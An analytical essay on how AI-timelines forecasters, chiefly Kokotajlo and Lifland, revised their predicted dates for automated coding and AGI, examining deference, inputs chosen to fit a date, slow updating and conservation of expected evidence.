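Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model introduced feedback from automated research, moved strongly towards earlier dates. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reasoned that AI was closer to automating research than he had thought and improving faster. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after full automation. Such an explosion requires three strong links: better AI must supply more research labour, that labour must produce more research despite limited compute, and that research must produce better AI.

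In Davidson's view, someone who doubts that AI supplied the labour should conclude that research had become more productive, because the faster progress must have come from somewhere. Tadepalli's argument suggests another source, growth in experimental compute, which doesn't require any of the three links to be stronger. For the second link, Davidson took a doubling of speed from labour alone as evidence that limited compute was not yet a severe bottleneck. If compute had grown faster too, the assessment is much weaker evidence of what labour can do without that growth.

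Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In 2025, Patel had expected the lack of continual learning to hold AI back for years.

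Mowshowitz made only a minor change. He put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argued that the companies had been reporting faster progress for months. Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before the assessment. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026. A forecaster who had believed Anthropic's figure therefore had little reason to revise in response to METR's 1.7x. Anyone who shared Greenblatt's expectation had more to explain, because a 70% gain is more than twice the 30% at the top of Greenblatt's range.

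## Revisions that no input explains

An attribution covers only what happens inside a model. Forecasters usually adjust the model's median before stating their own, so a revision to the stated date has two parts:

*change in stated median = change in model's median + change in adjustment*

A large adjustment to a model's result may explain none of a revision if the adjustment stays the same between forecasts. In April 2025, Lifland's preferred model gave December 2028 for a Superhuman Coder, and his own median was 2030. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project reported a model median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder with Lifland's inputs. He set his own at mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and training data shortages. The gap was about 18 months both times, so his judgement explains almost none of the two-year difference between his own medians.

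His 18-month allowance shrank in relative terms, from about 40% of the model's wait in April to about 30% in December. The 90th percentile of his distribution moved from 2062 to 2085, a much larger shift than the median's. For Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), he moved the model's date earlier rather than later. His median for TED-AI was two and a half years after his median for AC, compared with about five and a half years in the model.

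It isn't obvious why undiscovered mistakes should make a forecast too early. One argument is that models leave out steps that take time. The group's experience partly supports this, because the interpolation bug and the missing diminishing returns both made its first model's dates too early. But its later models underestimated progress in 2026, so Lifland's allowance for undiscovered mistakes moved his forecast further from the dates he now holds.

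Forecasters also give weight to methods outside their model. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland both gave some weight to a simple revenue trend. A leading AI company had roughly $20 billion in annual revenue, which would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031 if it grew 4.1-fold a year.

Kokotajlo also had a strong intuition that an AC was no more than five years away. He had learned to trust such intuitions, partly because he had relied on them almost entirely for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021. He expected events to roughly follow *AI 2027*, but a year or two later. The model gave later dates, and he mostly followed it. So far, evidence from 2026 has favoured his intuition.

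A judgement written as a rule is easier to examine than a feeling, because anyone can rerun the rule with other numbers. In August 2026, Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60% because it felt too confident to him. For the time from AC to TED-AI, he wrote a rule, which Lifland and colleagues describe. Each simulated run got a random maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, to represent the automation of hardware research. A quarter of the runs also got a minimum of six months, to represent unforeseen delays.

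Judgement can also enter a forecast through its inputs. In August 2026, Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt when he chose a five-month doubling time for the coding speedup instead of the 3.5 months implied by Anthropic's surveys. Over the 4.25 doublings he expected before an AC, this moved the date from his simple calculation about six months later. Someone attributing the revision to inputs would count those six months as a parameter change, although they came partly from other people's opinions.

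### Two histories of changing dates

The AI Futures Project has published Kokotajlo's AGI medians from 2018 onward and Lifland's from 2021 onward, with a reason for each change where it has one. The table stops at April 2025 because the later moves mostly followed from the new model and the events of that year.

| Forecaster | Date of new forecast | Change in AGI median | Reason recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
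| Kokotajlo | early 2020 | 2070 to 2050 | None |
| Kokotajlo | November 2020 | 2050 to 2030 | None |
| Kokotajlo | August 2021 | 2030 to 2029 | None |
| Kokotajlo | December 2022 | 2029 to 2027 | None, but he joined OpenAI that year |
| Kokotajlo | February 2025 | 2027 to 2028 | Lifland and Jurkovic's modelling argument, weaker pretraining |
| Lifland | July 2022 | 2060 to 2050 | Unexpectedly fast progress on two benchmarks |
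| Lifland | January 2024 | 2050 to 2038 | Mostly forgotten; probably GPT-4 and Cotra's revision |
| Lifland | mid-2024 | 2038 to 2035 | Mostly forgotten; partly time spent with people who had earlier dates |
| Lifland | December 2024 | 2035 to 2032 | Early model results, high scores on RE-Bench |
| Lifland | April 2025 | 2032 to 2031 | Model results |

Kokotajlo's median moved about 46 years in total until January 2026, counting moves in either direction. Of these, 43 came before February 2025, when a quantitative model is first recorded as a cause, and 41 have no recorded cause. Lifland's median moved about 34 years, 25 of them before his own model existed. He has mostly forgotten the reasons for 15 years of that movement, and he attributes ten to benchmark scores and eight to models, sometimes together with new evidence.

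Counting in years exaggerates Kokotajlo's first move, however. The medians of 2070 and 2050 are Lifland's guesses from the probabilities of 30% and then 40% that Kokotajlo gave for human-level AI by 2040. In odds, that change is small:

*(0.40 ÷ 0.60) ÷ (0.30 ÷ 0.70) = 1.6*

In 2022, Cotra's odds of transformative AI by 2036 roughly tripled, but her median moved only ten years. A median far in the future can move a long way on little evidence because each year that far out has so little probability.

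Kokotajlo's next twenty-year revision was a much larger change of mind. His earlier forecast was 40% by 2040, which implies about 23% by 2030 at a constant yearly rate. His new forecast was 50% by 2030, which multiplies the odds by 3.4, although it was for a "point of no return" and not for AGI. GPT-3 and Cotra's report both came out between the two forecasts, but the record contains no mention of either as a cause.

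The record is also unclear about the move to 2027, because it gives both early and late 2022 as the date Kokotajlo joined OpenAI. He may have changed his mind when he joined or after months there. The gaps in Lifland's memory are more surprising, since he was trying to remember changes only about two years old. Forecasters who want to explain a revision later have to write down their reasons when they make it.

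### Borrowed dates

Other people's opinions have moved Lifland's forecast both later and earlier. In 2021, when his forecast roughly matched that of Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, he discounted early dates because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them. Three years later, spending time with such people helped move his own date earlier.

These forecasters also influenced one another. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo for discussions that informed one of her main reasons for revising her forecast in 2022. Lifland thinks her revision probably contributed to his own move from 2050 to 2038. Lifland and Jurkovic then convinced Kokotajlo to move to 2028. Agreement among these forecasters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

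Deferring to someone can be reasonable, but other people can check the reasoning only if the forecaster borrows an argument and not just a date. If one forecaster says 2030, another says 2040 and each moves halfway towards the other, both will say 2035, and an outsider may mistake these for two independent estimates.

### Inputs chosen to fit a date

A more serious suspicion is that forecasters settle on a respectable date and then choose inputs that produce it. An Astral Codex Ten reader suspected Cotra of this, without accusing her of deliberate deceit, and noted that she had credited her 2022 revision mostly to further thought and conversation and less to events. More thought could have moved her estimate in either direction, but it moved the same way as opinion around her.

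Cotra had described these pressures herself in 2022. She thought she had an incentive to update slowly, because a large change would make her earlier view look less reasonable, while a small one left some chance that it would be proved right. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and an early date also justified her choice of career. For two years she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and almost none that they were too early, although most people would have thought them too early. She also spent far more time imagining fast progress than slow.

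Slow updating and social pressure would produce different patterns of revisions. Suppose the evidence supports 2030 and a slow updater starts at 2050, moving halfway each time. The published dates will be 2040, then 2035, then mid-2032, so anyone who knows the habit can predict the direction of the next revision. Social pressure should stop moving a forecaster who has reached the group's view. Cotra suspected that her 2040 median was already near her friends' median. Her later moves to earlier dates fit slow updating better than a single move to match her friends, but her friends may have moved too, and AI kept improving.

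A forecaster could have chosen almost any date for the AC between May 2027 and June 2030 and defended it with published figures. Kokotajlo's simple calculation of August 2026 gives the earlier date if the present coding speedup is 4x and the doubling time is 3.5 months, both from Anthropic's surveys. It gives the later date if they are 1.2x and seven months, both from METR's data.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), Daniel Filan suggested to Lifland that someone with different intuitions might fit the past data equally well but project that time horizons would become infinite in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland agreed that forecasts would depend on intuition until forecasters found a trend that most of them would extrapolate in roughly the same way.

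One reply to the suspicion is that people can check a forecaster's reasons whatever the motives behind them. Cotra's correction to the price of computation was right or wrong regardless of what her friends thought. Scott Alexander, defending her, added that her forecast would still have been much too late even if she had rounded the available estimate of algorithmic progress up instead of down. This reply works well for measured inputs, but less well for a required time horizon or the weights on Cotra's anchors, which nobody can look up.

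Models have also surprised their builders. Lifland's early versions in 2024 gave earlier dates than he expected, and the December 2025 model gave later dates than Kokotajlo's intuition did. Both men moved their forecasts towards their models' dates. If they had chosen every input to reproduce what they already believed, neither should have needed to revise his forecast.

Forecasters can also choose inputs before seeing the results. Lifland told AXRP that for the *AI 2027* model, he set each doubling to take 0.9 times as long as the last because that seemed roughly reasonable. He based the newer model's rate mainly on his blind estimates of how hard various doublings would be. He also gave some weight to fitting past data, but was uneasy about doing so because his belief that horizons would eventually become infinite barely depended on those data.

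In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased, even though they had tried to set most parameters without looking at the results. This precaution works better in a complicated model than in one with three inputs, where an experienced forecaster can guess the result. If forecasters published their inputs before running the model, readers could check whether they had set them without seeing the results.

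### When a forecaster expects to change their mind

A rational forecaster should not be able to predict the average direction of their next revision. If they expect new evidence to raise a probability on average, they already have a reason to raise it. This principle, called conservation of expected evidence, follows from the rules of probability:

*P(now) = chance of good news × P(after good news) + chance of bad news × P(after bad news)*

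Suppose a forecaster gives an AC a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. A report due next month has an 80% chance of raising this to 55% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 30%. The average is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 30, which is still 50%. The forecaster can therefore think an upward revision is likely, as long as the less likely downward revision would be larger.

The rule is exact for probabilities but not for medians. A median tends to move later each year that the milestone does not arrive, and the small chance of sudden arrival balances this. A mildly predictable drift towards later dates is therefore not a mistake, but a predictable move towards earlier dates needs more explanation.

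Kokotajlo made a prediction of the second kind on 30 December 2025. The AI Futures Project's announcement quotes him as saying he had private information that pushed him towards shorter timelines "in expectation". He planned to revisit his forecast in one to three months and expected to move it somewhat earlier. Neither the announcement nor its forum copy, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, put his median earlier than the model's.

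If he meant that he expected his average revision to be towards earlier dates, he should have made the expected revision immediately. If he meant only that he was more likely to move the date earlier than later, he could have been consistent, but only if the less likely move would have been larger, and he mentioned no such possibility. He may also have been reluctant to publish a change he couldn't explain, in which case the published median left out something he believed.

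His other expectations in the same post fit the rule better. He thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow down in the next year or two, and said he would move his forecast earlier if they kept their pace. He also named revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 as evidence for earlier dates, and twofold or less as evidence for later ones. When a forecaster states conditions like these in advance, readers can check later revisions against them.

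In April 2026 he moved his forecast earlier, as he had predicted. The AI Futures Project gave the update the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" One correct guess about direction is weak evidence of a flaw, because a random guess would be right half the time. The reasons he gave were also public, so it is unclear whether the private information contributed.

People also change their minds without any new evidence, because nobody works out everything that their beliefs imply. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's April update, one reader compared their own medians with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then thought more carefully and corrected theirs to slightly later dates. The reader admitted that their views weren't very stable on reflection. Reflection alone may therefore be enough to explain a revision of a few months.

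### Runs of revisions in one direction

Both histories contain ten moves up to November 2026, excluding half-year changes in January that may only be rounding. Kokotajlo's forecast moved earlier four times, then later three times, then earlier three times. Lifland's moved earlier five times, then later twice, then earlier three times. Each reversed direction only twice in nine opportunities. If every move were a fair coin flip, a ten-move history would have two or fewer reversals about 9% of the time.

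That is only a hint of slow updating. The 2026 revisions concern different milestones from the earlier ones, and the two men influenced each other and saw the same news, so their histories aren't independent tests. Hindsight also makes runs of revisions in the same direction look more suspicious than they are. If AGI arrives around 2030, a forecaster who started at 2060 must eventually move about thirty years earlier, and a series of real surprises would produce the same run as a reluctance to update. Conservation of expected evidence applies to the average revision across all the ways events could have gone, and we can observe only one of them.

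The fact that many forecasters made the same error doesn't settle the matter either. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had also been too cautious. But all of them were forecasting the same 18 months, so one unexpected acceleration could have made nearly everyone wrong at once.

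Kokotajlo and Lifland moved later during much of that period and reversed in 2026. Slow updating doesn't explain a reversal, but overreaction might. A test exists for forecasters who repeatedly give a probability for the same event. If their revisions are unpredictable, the squares of all the changes until the question is settled should add up, on average, to

*p × (1 − p)*

where *p* is the first probability. Greenblatt's probability that AI research would be fully automated by about the start of 2029 went from 25% to 15% and then to almost 30%. The squared changes add up to about 0.03, against an expected total of 0.19 by the time the answer is known. His reversal is therefore well within what a rational forecaster might do. The same test is impossible for Kokotajlo's and Lifland's histories, because they record medians and not the probability of one event by one fixed date.
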